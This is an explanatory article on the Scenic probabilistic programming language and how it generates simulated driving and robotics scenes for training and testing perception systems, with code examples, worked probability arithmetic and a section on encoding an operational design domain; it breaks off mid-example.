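# Probabilistic scenario programming languages for generating perception training and test scenes

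## What a scenario program is and what it is used for

A scenario program is source code that describes a probability distribution over scenes. A scene is one arrangement of objects and conditions at a single moment, such as the cars on a road, their positions and directions, the weather and the amount of light. Each sample from the program gives a different scene. A simulator turns the scene into an image or other sensor data, which engineers use to train or test a perception system, meaning software that finds and classifies objects in such data. Driving is the usual application, though the method also works for robots and aircraft. A prominent language for writing these programs is Scenic, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first described in 2018.

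### The data problem

Suppose a team has a neural network that detects cars in camera images, and suspects that it does badly when one car partly hides another. To test this, the team needs many labelled images of that situation. Collecting them on real roads is slow and expensive because someone has to process and label every picture. Some situations, such as car accidents, are too rare or dangerous to collect. Simulated images avoid both problems, and the software can label them correctly because it placed the cars in the scene.

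The team still has to decide what to put where, and placing objects uniformly at random doesn't work. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of twelve cars placed this way. Some will face sideways or backward, and some will overlap their neighbours. Redrawing until the whole arrangement looks plausible is impractical. If a plausible car must point within 15 degrees of the direction of traffic, a random heading passes with probability 30/360, or 1/12. All twelve cars pass together with probability (1/12)¹², about one in nine trillion, even before checking for collisions. The distribution itself therefore has to encode the knowledge that cars follow roads. Fremont and colleagues show bumper-to-bumper traffic in orderly lanes, generated by a program of about twenty lines.

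### From program to labelled image

Several parties supply the parts of the pipeline, and it helps to know who is responsible for which.

| Part | What it contributes | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario program | The distribution over scenes | The team that needs the data |
| Compiler and sampler | Concrete scenes drawn from that distribution | The developers of the language |
| Simulator library | The object types, roads and permitted positions that programs can use | Whoever connects the language to the simulator |
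| Interface layer | Each scene, converted to the simulator's input format | Whoever connects the language to the simulator |
| Simulator | Images or other sensor data | A game studio, company or research group |
| Perception system | Detections, to compare with the labels | The team that trains or tests it |

Scenic itself includes only general geometric concepts. Lanes, kerbs and car models come from the simulator library, which Scenic's documentation calls a "world model", although nothing in it is learned from data. According to Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators*, such a library can contain classes of objects, regions of interest (such as one for each road) and a workspace that defines where objects are allowed to be. For scenarios with movement, it also lists the actions that moving agents can take.

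A good library makes the programs short. Scenic's tutorial gives this one for Grand Theft Auto V, a video game whose streets serve as a source of realistic images:

```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import Car
ego = new Car
new Car
```

The program creates two cars without specifying a position or direction for either. The library's definition of a car therefore places each one at a uniformly random point on the road, facing along the road at that point. The name `ego` marks the object from whose viewpoint the scene is defined, here the car carrying the camera. Phrases called specifiers override the defaults, and requirements exclude unwanted scenes.

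The sampler produces a scene, which Scenic's *Scene Generation* page describes as a set of objects, a concrete value for each of their properties, and a concrete value for each global parameter. A scenario is a distribution over such scenes. If objects move, the scenario also covers their behaviour over time, and Scenic keeps running after the first frame. At each time step it determines each agent's next action, such as a steering angle or a braking force, and the simulator carries it out.

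The simulator limits what a program can generate. A program cannot include a kind of object that the simulator cannot draw. In Grand Theft Auto V, the shapes of the car models are fixed, so a program can vary only which model appears and its overall colour. Other simulators return laser range measurements (lidar) or trajectories instead of camera images, and Fremont and colleagues have also put distributions on physical quantities such as mass.

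### Generating scenes and inferring causes

Scenic belongs to the family of probabilistic programming languages, in which ordinary code can make random choices and a whole program therefore stands for a probability distribution. Most of these languages serve a different purpose, inference. An analyst writes down how hidden causes z produce data x, supplies some actual data, and asks which causes are likely given that data:

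p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

If x were a photograph of a street, inference would estimate what arrangement of cars produced it. Inference remains the centre of the field. The organisers of *LAFI 2026*, a workshop at the leading programming languages conference POPL, describe its subject as languages with built-in support for probabilistic or differentiable models and for inference over them.

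Someone who generates scenes has no photograph yet. The random choices in the program define a distribution p(s) over candidate scenes s, the author adds conditions that every scene must meet, and the sampler draws from

p(s | conditions hold) = p(s) / Pr(conditions hold), for scenes that meet the conditions,

with probability zero for all others. (For continuous quantities such as position, p is a density.) The two formulas have the same structure, since both restrict a distribution to the cases that agree with some fact, and Fremont and colleagues call the two tasks closely related. The difference lies in what the user wants back. Inference usually ends in a judgement about causes, while generation ends in a large supply of varied scenes, each of which a simulator can render.

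Fremont and colleagues give two reasons for making Scenic a new language rather than a library for an existing one. New syntax made programs clearer and shorter than a library could, and a separate language could restrict what programmers write. For example, an `if` statement or a loop in Scenic cannot depend on a random value. Restrictions of this kind let the sampler discard large parts of the space of candidate scenes before it draws any samples. They also give the programmer less freedom, though according to Scenic's tutorial, workarounds often exist.

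### From one fixed scene to a generic scenario

The same language can describe a single test case or almost everything that might happen on a road. Fremont and colleagues distinguish four levels of description, from most specific to most general. A concrete scene, "a car at 1.2 m × 4 m", comes out the same every time. Adding noise gives "a car near 1.2 m × 4 m", a narrow distribution around the original. A structured scenario, such as "a badly-parked car", fixes a relation between the car and the kerb but lets the street, the car model and the light vary. The fourth level is a generic scenario, "a car on the road".

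An author can reach the middle of this range by tightening a general scenario or by loosening a concrete one, such as a scene on which the detector is known to have failed. Fremont and colleagues think the middle is probably the most useful part of the range, and simple arithmetic supports this view. If one in a thousand generic scenes contains a badly parked car, a set of 10,000 images will include about ten, too few to measure the detector's performance on them. A program that specifies a badly parked car puts one in every image, but the resulting set can't be used to estimate how often such cars occur on real streets.

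### Testing, training and debugging

Testing under chosen conditions is the simplest use. The team writes one scenario for each condition it cares about, generates a test set from each, and compares the scores. For a detector the usual scores are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of the objects really there that the detector reports:

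precision = true detections / all detections

recall = true detections / all real objects

If an image contains twelve cars and a detector reports ten, nine of them correctly, its precision is 9/10, or 90%, and its recall is 9/12, or 75%. Both numbers depend on the distribution the test set is drawn from, so a score for "rain" measures performance on rain as a particular program describes it and a particular simulator renders it.

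A team with no special condition in mind can write a very general program for the system's whole operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, such as certain road types, weather and light. The team can then search the domain for scenes on which the system breaks its specification, a process called falsification.

The same kind of program can also produce training data for rare events. The team generates instances of a hard case and either adds them to the training set or replaces part of the set with them. Replacement is the cleaner experiment because the set stays the same size, so any improvement must come from its content. In Fremont and colleagues' study of overlapping cars, a larger share of images showing overlap improved detection of overlapping cars without harming performance on ordinary images.

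To debug a failure, the team writes a program that reproduces the failing scene exactly, then varies some features while holding others fixed. For example, it might vary the car's position but not its model, or the time of day but not the car's position. If the failure disappears when only one feature changes, that feature may be the cause. Once the team has found the cause, it can write a scenario that captures it and retrain the network on samples from that scenario, so that the network does not just memorise the one image it got wrong.

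The training data for these uses need not be purely synthetic. Generated images can supplement real ones, or test a network trained only on real ones. All three uses assume that a detector's behaviour on simulated images gives some indication of its behaviour on real roads. Fremont and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained only on images from Grand Theft Auto V performed well on real photographs. That result is encouraging, but it covers one game and one task, so whether the assumption holds remains an open question for each new simulator.

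### Scenic's versions and simulators

Probabilistic languages for describing scenes existed before Scenic. Quicksand, from 2014, was a tool for procedural modelling, the automatic construction of shapes and layouts in computer graphics. Picture, from 2015, performed inference, recovering a three-dimensional scene from an image. Neither was designed to generate training or test sets for perception systems.

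Scenic began as a Berkeley technical report in April 2018. The conference version, *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019), covers only static scenes, so a program could place a car but not make it drive. Its main case study used Grand Theft Auto V, and a second example used Webots, a robotics simulator. A later preprint, also titled *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), extended the language to agents that act over time, so a badly parked car could now pull out as the ego vehicle approaches. The preprint became a journal article in 2022. By then the group had also applied Scenic to two industrial systems, an aircraft navigation system from Boeing and Baidu's Apollo driving platform.

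According to Scenic's version history, version 2.0 added moving agents and a shared library for driving scenarios, and 2.1 completed the tools for combining several scenarios into one. Scenic still treated each object as a rectangle seen from above, so it could not put a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because it counted the overlapping rectangles as a collision. Its treatment of visibility was a worse problem for perception work. It ignored occlusion, so it could count a car as visible when a lorry stood in front of it. A team that relied on this check would have had images in which the car it asked for was hidden.

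Version 3, presented in 2023, gave objects three-dimensional positions and exact shapes. It checks visibility by tracing rays from the viewer, so it accounts for objects that block the view. It also accepts requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for describing properties over time with operators such as "always" and "until".

The change causes problems for anyone who works from the older papers. Programs now need the word `new` to create an object, and the notation for random ranges had already changed in version 2. An author will notice those differences quickly but could more easily miss a changed default. Since version 3.0, Scenic no longer requires objects to be visible from the ego unless the program or the simulator library specifies it. The library for Grand Theft Auto V specifies it for cars, but with another library, an old program might produce test images with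 nothing in them to detect.

Scenic's package page gives 3.1.1 as the current release. The latest release shown in a listing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is dated 7 May 2026. Under the project's numbering rules, a program written for 3.0 should still run in 3.1. The language is also used outside the papers that introduced it. ScenicRules, a benchmark for driving systems that must weigh conflicting objectives, uses Scenic to write its traffic scenarios.

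Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page lists six simulators:

- a simple Newtonian physics simulator that comes with Scenic and draws traffic from above
- CARLA, a driving simulator
- Grand Theft Auto V, where programs control the cars, the time of day and the weather
- LGSVL, a driving simulator from LG
- Webots
- X-Plane, a flight simulator, for aircraft that taxi on the ground

The built-in simulator is useful for debugging a program but produces no camera images, so perception work needs one of the other simulators. The page lists CARLA versions 0.9.9 to 0.9.13 as tested. CARLA's developers publish their own *Scenic* guide, which requires Python 3.10 or higher.

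Some scenario programs are easy to move between simulators. Scenarios that use Scenic's shared driving library run in the built-in simulator, CARLA or LGSVL. According to Scenic's documentation, switching between them requires changing one command-line option, plus a suitable map for LGSVL. A program written with the library for Grand Theft Auto V cannot be switched this way, and its author would have to rewrite whatever depends on that game's roads and car models.

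## Writing a scene as a program

A Scenic program for a badly parked car takes six lines. An author can build it up in three stages, starting with a single car on the road:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
```

The first line loads the simulator library for Grand Theft Auto V. It works like an ordinary import, except that a command-line option can substitute another library. The second line creates the ego car, which takes all its properties from the library's definition of a car. Scenic's tutorial shows that definition in slightly simplified form:

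```
class Car:
    position: new Point on road
    heading: roadDirection at self.position
    width: self.model.width
    length: self.model.length
    model: CarModel.defaultModel()
    requireVisible: True
```

`road` is a region, Scenic's term for a set of points in space, and `new Point on road` picks a point in it uniformly at random. `roadDirection` is a vector field, which assigns a direction to every point on the map, here the nominal direction of traffic. The class takes the car's heading from the field at the car's position, so the car faces along the road. The library draws the car's model from a distribution over several cars, and the model determines the car's width and length. Scenic evaluates the defaults afresh for each object, so ten cars get independent positions and models.

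The `heading` line works only in Scenic's 2D mode. In 3D mode, Scenic calculates an object's heading from its orientation, and a class has to set a default for `parentOrientation` instead.

### Parking the car at the kerb

The second stage adds a car at a random place along the kerb:

```
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
new Car left of spot by 0.25
```

`visible curb` means the part of the kerb that the ego can see. An `OrientedPoint` is a position with a direction attached. It is not a physical object and never appears in the scene, but it gives the author something to measure from. The kerb region has a preferred direction, along the road, and `spot` takes on that direction. It therefore defines a local coordinate system, with one axis along the street and the other across it. `left of spot by 0.25` leaves a gap of 25 cm between the kerb and the car, whichever way the street runs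 on the map. (This assumes that traffic keeps to the right, as it does in the game. With traffic on the left, the same line would put the car on the pavement.)

According to Scenic's *Objects and Classes Reference*, an object's view extends 50 m in every direction by default. A "visible" spot can therefore be behind the ego, unless the library or the author narrows the ego's view to match the camera.

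For the third stage, the author turns the car away from the kerb. The whole program now reads:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

`Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` chooses the side to which the car turns, and `Range(10, 20)` chooses the angle in degrees. The program needs `relative to roadDirection` because Scenic measures plain headings anticlockwise from north. With `facing badAngle` alone, every car would point within 20 degrees of north, whatever the direction of its street. The program would still compile, so the programmer would notice the mistake only in the images.

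The gap has also grown from 0.25 m to 0.5 m, and simple geometry shows why it helps. According to Scenic's *Specifiers Reference*, `left of` an oriented point calculates the car's position from its width and ignores the angle at which the car stands. For a car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long, the centre lies 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 m from the kerb. At an angle θ to the kerb, one corner of the car reaches this far from the centre towards the kerb:

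reach = 1 × cos θ + 2.25 × sin θ

The reach is 1.38 m at 10 degrees, 1.55 m at 15 degrees and 1.71 m at 20 degrees, so a corner crosses the kerb line above about 14 degrees, by up to 21 cm. With the original gap of 0.25 m, it would cross at every angle in the range. Whether Scenic keeps such a scene depends on the region where the library requires cars to stay.

### Other ways to describe a position

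People describe positions in several ways that sound alike but differ in their geometry. Scenic has a phrase for each:

| Description | Scenic phrase | What sets the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m west of the taxi | `at (-3, 0) relative to taxi.position` | The map |
| 3 m to the taxi's left | `left of taxi by 3` | The taxi |
| 10 m behind the taxi, as the ego sees it | `beyond taxi by 10` | The line of sight from the ego |
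| 10 m along the road from the taxi | `following roadDirection from taxi for 10` | The road, even if it bends |

The distances differ too. In the first row, the 3 m separates the centres of the two cars, while in the second it separates their sides. For the last row, Scenic follows the road in short straight steps, a method known as forward Euler. From a point pₖ it moves a small distance h in the direction F(pₖ) that the field gives there:

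pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + h F(pₖ)

On a sharp bend, large steps would drift off the curve, so Scenic lets the author of a vector field choose the step size.

### Random values

Scenic's *Distributions Reference* lists six built-in distributions:

| Distribution | Value |
|---|---|
| `Range(low, high)` | Any real number in the interval, all equally likely |
| `DiscreteRange(low, high)` | Any whole number in the interval, all equally likely |
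| `Uniform(a, b, ...)` | One of the listed values, all equally likely |
| `Discrete({a: 3, b: 1})` | One of the listed values, with the given weights (here a three times out of four) |
| `Normal(mean, stdDev)` | A number from a normal distribution |
| `TruncatedNormal(mean, stdDev, low, high)` | The same, confined to an interval |

Authors can add their own. Fremont and colleagues mention a distribution for the distance between two cars that someone has learned from real data.

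A name in a Scenic program stands for one draw per scene, however often the program uses it. Suppose an author writes:

```
x = Range(0, 1)
y = (x, x)
```

The point `y` always lies on the diagonal of the unit square, because both coordinates are the same number. Both exceed 0.9 in one scene out of ten, whereas two independent draws would both exceed it in one scene out of a hundred. Sharing a draw is useful when two properties should match, such as the colours of two vans from one company. It can also spoil a data set. If the author adds a second badly parked car and reuses `badAngle`, the two cars will be at the same angle to the road in every image.

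The function `resample` makes a fresh draw from the same distribution. Scenic's *Built-in Functions Reference* gives an example in which the parameters of the distribution are themselves random:

```
x = Uniform(0, 5)
y = Range(x, x+1)
z = resample(y)
```

Here `y` and `z` are different numbers, but `resample` keeps the value of `x`. Half the time both lie between 0 and 1, and half the time both lie between 5 and 6. The function accepts only the basic built-in distributions. It would refuse `badAngle`, which is a product of two draws, because Scenic could not tell which parts of an expression the author wants to draw again. A function solves this problem, since each call creates new draws:

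```
def badAngle():
    return Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
```

### What the ban on random branching costs

Scenic bans `if` statements and loops that depend on random values, except in the behaviours of moving agents. This rules out some programs that authors will want to write.

A Scenic program cannot use a loop of random length to place between one and five parked cars, because Python's `range` function does not accept random values in Scenic. The simplest solution is to fix the number of cars in each program and mix the resulting images in the desired proportions. In *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) tested a robot vacuum cleaner in separate variants of one room, with the number of toys on the floor fixed at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16.

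Conditional rules are harder. Suppose that cars should keep a distance of at least 10 m in dry weather and 20 m in rain. The author cannot write "if it rains", but can state the rule as a requirement:

```
rain = Uniform(0, 1)
gap = Range(10, 30)
require rain == 0 or gap > 20
```

This gives correct distances but makes rain less frequent. Half the candidate scenes are dry, and Scenic keeps all of them. The other half are rainy, and Scenic discards half of those because their gap is below 20 m. Rain therefore falls in 1/4 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 1/3 of the finished scenes, although the program appears to set its probability to 1/2. The programmer can keep it at 1/2 by removing the requirement and putting the rule in the range, with `gap = Range(10 + 10*rain, 30)`.

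Scenic provides a version of Python's `filter` that accepts random lists, so a program can filter a list before choosing from it. For example, if a program picks [−1, 1, 2] or [−3, 4] at random, filters out the negative numbers and then randomly picks one of the remaining numbers, it returns 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each and 4 with probability 1/2. A program can use the same method to pick a random road with exactly two lanes.

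To pass a random value to a function from an outside Python package, a scene's author must wrap the function with `distributionFunction`, except inside requirements and behaviours.

### How Scenic resolves specifiers

In most object-oriented languages, a programmer calculates an object's properties first and then passes them to a constructor. To place a bus half a metre from the kerb, the programmer would choose the model, look up its width, calculate the centre and pass on both the model and the position. Someone could write a dedicated constructor for "car left of something by some distance", but Fremont and colleagues point out that these would multiply, since every combination of properties would need its own. In Scenic, the author lists independent specifiers in any order:

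```
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    with model CarModel.models['BUS']
```

The 0.5 m separates the kerb from the side of the bus, while the `position` property stores its centre. The centre therefore lies 0.5 + width/2 from the kerb. That is 1.75 m for a bus 2.5 m wide and 1.35 m for a car 1.7 m wide. The position depends on the width, and the width depends on the model. Scenic sorts out such dependencies in five steps:

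1. **Check for double assignments.** If two specifiers set the same property with equal priority, Scenic reports an error. In this example, `left of` sets the position and, at a lower priority, the direction, while `with` sets the model, so there is no conflict.
2. **Collect the properties.** Scenic combines the properties that the specifiers set with all those that the class defines, such as width and length.
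3. **Fill in the defaults.** The width has no specifier, so Scenic takes the rule `self.model.width` from the class. It ignores the default position, a random point on the road, because `left of` already supplies one.
4. **Build the dependency graph.** Position needs width, and width needs model. If the dependencies form a circle, Scenic reports an error.
5. **Sort and evaluate.** Scenic works out the model first, then the width, then the position.

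The badly parked car adds another dependency. Because `roadDirection` varies from place to place, Scenic must determine the car's position before it can compute which way the car faces.

Both kinds of error are easy to produce. `new Car at (10, 20), left of spot by 0.5` sets the position twice. `new Car left of (10, 20), facing toward (0, 0)` is circular. A bare pair of coordinates has no direction, so "left" has to mean the new car's left. The car's position therefore depends on its orientation, which `facing toward` computes from its position. The author can avoid this by measuring from an oriented point or another object, which already has a direction.

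Scenic's tutorial sometimes shortens the bus example to `left of curb`. According to the specifier reference, `left of` accepts a vector, an oriented point or an object, but a kerb is a region, so defining `spot` first is safer.

### Requirements

Scenic automatically imposes some requirements on every object. An object must lie completely inside its container, which is the whole workspace unless its `regionContainedIn` property names a smaller region. It must not intersect another object unless either has `allowCollisions` set to true. It must be visible from the ego if `requireVisible` is true, as it is for the game's cars.

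Scenic's class reference still describes the collision check as comparing bounding boxes, the smallest boxes that enclose the objects. According to Vin and colleagues, version 3 compares the objects' exact shapes instead.

Authors add their own conditions with `require`. The following program, adapted from Scenic's tutorial, produces an oncoming car 20 to 40 m ahead:

```
ego = new Car
car2 = new Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40)),
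    facing roadDirection,
    with viewAngle 30 deg
require car2 can see ego
```

The second car has a narrow field of view, 30 degrees wide. If the ego lies inside it, the second car must be pointing roughly towards the camera. Without the requirement, the author would have to work out every place on the map where an oncoming car could stand at that distance, and leave out all one-way streets. The phrase `facing roadDirection` is necessary because, since version 3.0, `offset by` turns a new object the same way as the ego by default. A car ahead of the ego that faces the same way would never see it. (`viewAngle` is the name from the two-dimensional versions. The current class reference lists `viewAngles`, a pair of horizontal and vertical angles.)

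A requirement can also narrow a scenario that someone else wrote. A user imports the file, which brings in its objects and requirements, and adds a line such as "the taxi must be on Fifth Avenue" without changing the original. A number in brackets, as in `require[0.5]`, makes a requirement soft, so it only has to hold with at least that probability.

The way a program specifies visibility affects which cars appear in perception data. `new Car visible` places the centre of the car within the ego's view, whereas the condition `ego can see car` accepts a car if any part of it is visible. Only the second form can produce cars that are cut off at the edge of the picture with their centres outside it, which a detector also has to handle on real roads.

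### Mutation and global parameters

Sometimes the starting point is a single concrete scene, such as one that an engineer has reconstructed from real data. The `mutate` statement turns it into a distribution by adding Gaussian noise. If the author has named the parked car `parked`, one line is enough:

```
mutate parked
```

By default, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m along each horizontal axis and 5 degrees in direction, and leaves the height unchanged. The result must still satisfy all requirements. `mutate parked by 2` doubles the noise, and `mutate` without a name applies to every object the program has created so far.

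The default noise is large for a car parked at the kerb. If the car is parallel to the kerb and 0.5 m from it, noise with a standard deviation of 1 m pushes it across the kerb line in about 31% of draws. `mutate parked by 0.2` reduces the standard deviations to 0.2 m and 1 degree, and the car then crosses the line in about 0.6% of draws. An author can also set the noise for position and direction separately, or write a custom mutator for other properties.

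Weather and time of day belong to no single object, so Scenic treats them as global parameters:

```
param weather = Discrete({'SUNNY': 3, 'SNOW': 1})
param time = Range(8, 20)
```

According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, global parameters have no meaning within Scenic, which only includes their values in the scene. The simulator's interface must interpret them, so the valid names and units differ between simulators. In X-Plane, for example, one parameter is named `'sim/weather/cloud_type[0]'`. Scenic itself therefore cannot detect a misspelled weather type.

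The author can override a parameter on the command line. With the option `--param weather SNOW`, the program above produces only snowy scenes, so the author can generate a sunny and a snowy test set from the same file. A parameter value set in the program takes precedence over a simulator library's default.

### Adding the third dimension

A flat map is adequate for most driving scenes but not for aircraft, hilly ground or furnished rooms. In Scenic 3, an object's shape is a box by default, but the author can instead use a mesh (a surface made of triangles) from a standard 3D file. Scenic takes the object's dimensions from the file unless the author sets them, and an initial rotation sets which side is the front. Exact geometry is slow to compute. According to Vin and colleagues, Scenic first runs quick tests that settle the simple cases, which can speed up sampling by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

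Direction now takes three angles. Yaw turns an object about the vertical axis, pitch raises or lowers its nose, and roll tips it sideways. Scenic applies them in that order, each about axes that the earlier turns have already moved, and starts from a reference called the parent orientation:

orientation = parent orientation × yaw × pitch × roll

where each term stands for a rotation. The parent orientation is the map's by default, but it can come from another object. `new Object ahead of plane by 100` places an object 100 m in front of an aircraft and aligns it with the aircraft. With `with roll 180 deg` added, it flies upside down.

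Some older phrases became ambiguous in three dimensions. An aircraft "facing toward" a runway might fly level in the runway's direction or point its nose down at it. Vin and colleagues therefore made `facing toward` set only the yaw and added `facing directly toward`, which also sets the pitch. In their example, a ball hovers 1.25 units above the ground, with an aircraft on the ground 2 units away on each side. The aircraft using `facing toward` stays level, while the one using `facing directly toward` pitches up by about 32 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 1.25/2.

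The meaning of `on` also had to change. In earlier versions it put an object's centre on a surface, which in three dimensions would sink a chair halfway into the floor. Each object now has a base point, by default the bottom centre of its bounding box, and `on` puts that point on the surface. A class for paintings could move the base point to the middle of the back so that paintings hang on walls. Objects on an uneven surface lie flat against it unless the author specifies otherwise.

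`on` can also adjust a position that another specifier has set. Normally, two specifiers that both set the position cause an error, but Scenic makes an exception for `on`. Suppose one car should be 10 m ahead of another on an uneven mountain road. `ahead of` alone gives the right distance but may put the car inside the slope. Adding `on road` makes Scenic project the point 10 m ahead onto the road.

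The two phrases also suggest different directions for the car, so Scenic needs a rule to choose between them. It gives each specifier a priority for each property it sets, where 1 is the highest:

| Phrase | Source of the parent orientation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| `new Object ahead of plane by 100` | The aircraft | 3 |
| `new Object ahead of plane by 100, on ground` | The ground | 2 |
| The same with `with parentOrientation (0, 90 deg, 0)` added | The author's own angles | 1 |

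A Mars rover scenario from Scenic's tutorial combines most of these features. The ground consists of 60 small random hills. The program places a rock between the rover and its goal, with a pipe on either side of the rock and a gap between the pipes that is 1.2 times the rover's width. A requirement keeps the direction to this bottleneck within 10 degrees of the direction to the goal, so the rover's planning software has to evaluate climbing over the rock. The pipes should lie level and partly buried, but `on ground` would tilt them to match the slope. The program therefore sets their parent orientation explicitly, and the ground's class allows collisions so objects can sink into it.

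### Moving agents and image sequences

A single scene gives one image from each camera. To produce a sequence, the program also has to describe how objects act over time, and in Scenic it does so with behaviours. The badly parked car can pull out as the ego approaches if it has this behaviour, from Fremont and colleagues:

```
behavior WaitUntilClose(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
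        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The car does nothing until the ego is within 15 m, and then it follows the lane. `FollowLaneBehavior` comes from Scenic's shared driving library, so the program has to load that library instead of the one for Grand Theft Auto V. At each time step, a behaviour either takes actions or waits, and the simulator then returns the new state to Scenic.

A behaviour can branch on random values because Scenic draws them while the simulation runs. In another of Fremont and colleagues' examples, a driver brakes when a pedestrian comes too close. The program draws the distance that triggers braking, between 4 and 7 m, once at the start, and draws a new braking strength at every step.

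Interrupts add a complication to an existing behaviour without changing its code:

```
behavior FollowAvoidingObstacles():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 5:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

Scenic checks the condition at every time step. When an object comes within 5 m, Scenic pauses lane following and applies full braking for one step. It then resumes lane following where it left off, unless the object is still too close. A behaviour can have several interrupts, and those listed later take precedence, so an author can give collision avoidance priority over overtaking, and overtaking priority over ordinary driving.

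Authors can build scenarios from other scenarios in the same way. An author can define a scenario `ParkedCar` with the gap to the kerb as an argument, then write `do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)` to get two parked cars with different gaps. Scenic can also run scenarios one after another or choose among them at random. A scenario can have preconditions, such as a road shoulder to park on. If the options are a red-light runner, a jaywalker and a parked car, and the road has no shoulder, Scenic chooses between the first two with equal probability, provided that their own preconditions hold.

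Scenarios that start partway through a run can create objects in full view of the camera, making them appear out of nowhere in the image sequence. In an example from Fremont and colleagues, a new parked car appears every 30 seconds. They note that a real program should probably require each car to start out of the ego's sight.

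## Stating the operating domain in the program

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system usually starts as a written document. A scenario program can describe the same conditions in a form that a computer can sample. Fremont and colleagues regard such a program as a specification of the environments in which the system should operate correctly with high probability. Most parts of an ODD have a natural counterpart in Scenic:

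| Part of the ODD | Counterpart in the program |
|---|---|
| Road types | Regions, such as all roads with two lanes |
| Numerical limits | Ranges |
| Weather and light | Global parameters with a distribution |
| Exclusions | Requirements, or values that the program leaves out |

### From five lines of text to a program

Suppose the ODD for a car detector consists of five lines:

1. The vehicle drives on two-lane roads.
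2. Other cars may be up to 50 m ahead.
3. The vehicle drives by day and at night.
4. It drives in dry weather and in light rain.
5. It does not drive itself at junctions.

For the CARLA simulator, a developer could turn this into the following program:

```
param map = localPath('Town05.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town05'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

param weather = Discrete({
    'ClearNoon': 72, 'SoftRainNoon': 8,
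    'ClearNight': 18, 'SoftRainNight': 2})

oddRoad = Uniform(*filter(lambda r: len(r.lanes) == 2, network.roads))
ego = new Car on oddRoad
other = new Car following roadDirection from ego for Range(8, 50)
require (distance from ego to intersection) > 20
```

The first three lines load one of CARLA's towns and the matching simulator library, which reads the road network from the map file. `network.roads` lists the ordinary roads, excluding the stretches inside junctions, and `intersection` is the region made up of all the junctions. The four weather names are CARLA presets that each set both the rain and the position of the sun. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses the same filter construction to pick a random four-way intersection from a map.

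The program is short, but its author had to settle many questions that the text leaves open:

| Line of the ODD | What the code settles |
|---|---|
| 1. Two-lane roads | The road has two lanes in total. One-way roads with two lanes qualify, and roads with two lanes in each direction do not. |
| 2. Cars up to 50 m ahead | The distance runs along the road, from centre to centre. There is always exactly one other car, at least 8 m away and facing the same way as the ego. |
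| 3. Day and night | Day means noon. There is no dawn or dusk. One scene in five is at night. |
| 4. Dry weather and light rain | Light rain is whatever CARLA's preset produces. The road is never still wet after the rain has stopped. One scene in ten is rainy. |
| 5. Not at junctions | The ego's centre is more than 20 m from any junction. The other car may be in the middle of one. |

Some of these are reasonable simplifications, but at least one is a mistake. The program never produces oncoming traffic, which most drivers meet all the time on a two-way road. Leaving out dusk is also a serious problem for a camera, because a low sun causes glare and long shadows that noon and night scenes don't reproduce.

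Automatic translation raises the same questions. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes software that turns crash descriptions into Scenic programs for CARLA. It converts "daytime" to 12:00 and "nighttime" to 22:00, and replaces each weather term with a preset. These fixed rules make the conversion repeatable, but they move a crash that happened at 18:30 on a winter evening to 22:00.

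### Which scenes are possible, and how often they occur

The program defines which scenes can occur and how often each kind occurs. An ODD text usually defines only which scenes can occur. Line 4 of the example permits light rain but does not specify whether it should fall in 1% of the scenes or in half of them.

The same gap appears in the terms that driving researchers use. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a "logical scenario" as a set of variables ψᵢ, each with an interval of allowed values:

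LS = {(ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ])}

A concrete scenario takes one value from each interval. The definition of a logical scenario contains no probabilities, so two teams could generate very different test sets from the same one. According to *scenario.center* (2024), some researchers refine the concept by separating logical scenario classes, which declare the parameters, from instances, which include distributions.

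Scenic's `Range(8, 50)` is a uniform distribution, which is easy to miss because it looks like an interval. It puts half of the other cars more than 29 m away, whereas most gaps on a busy road would be much shorter. Scenic also lets a programmer state an interval alone. Chang and colleagues use `VerifaiRange` for speeds and braking forces, which leaves the choice of values to VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain learned components.

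Combinations of conditions need particular care. Suppose the team knows that rain falls 10% of the time and that 20% of driving takes place at night. If the two are independent, 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the scenes are rainy nights, or about 80 in a set of 4,000. If rain falls on 20% of nights, the share is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or about 160 scenes. Rain can still fall 10% of the time overall, provided that it falls in only 7.5% of the daytime scenes:

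| Condition | Scenes if independent | Scenes if rain falls on 20% of nights |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 2,880 | 2,960 |
| Rainy day | 320 | 240 |
| Dry night | 720 | 640 |
| Rainy night | 80 | 160 |

Both columns satisfy the ODD and agree with the team's two figures. The program above uses the first column, and changing the weights to 74, 6, 16 and 4 would switch it to the second. Writing rain and night as two separate parameters would automatically give the first column, because Scenic draws separate parameters independently. The choice of column matters most for rare combinations, and a wrong choice carries over into any estimate of how often the system fails.

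Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, show how to write a dependence of this kind. Their program describes an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the X-Plane simulator and draws clouds and rain as a pair:

```
clouds_and_rain = Discrete({
    (Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), 0): 2,
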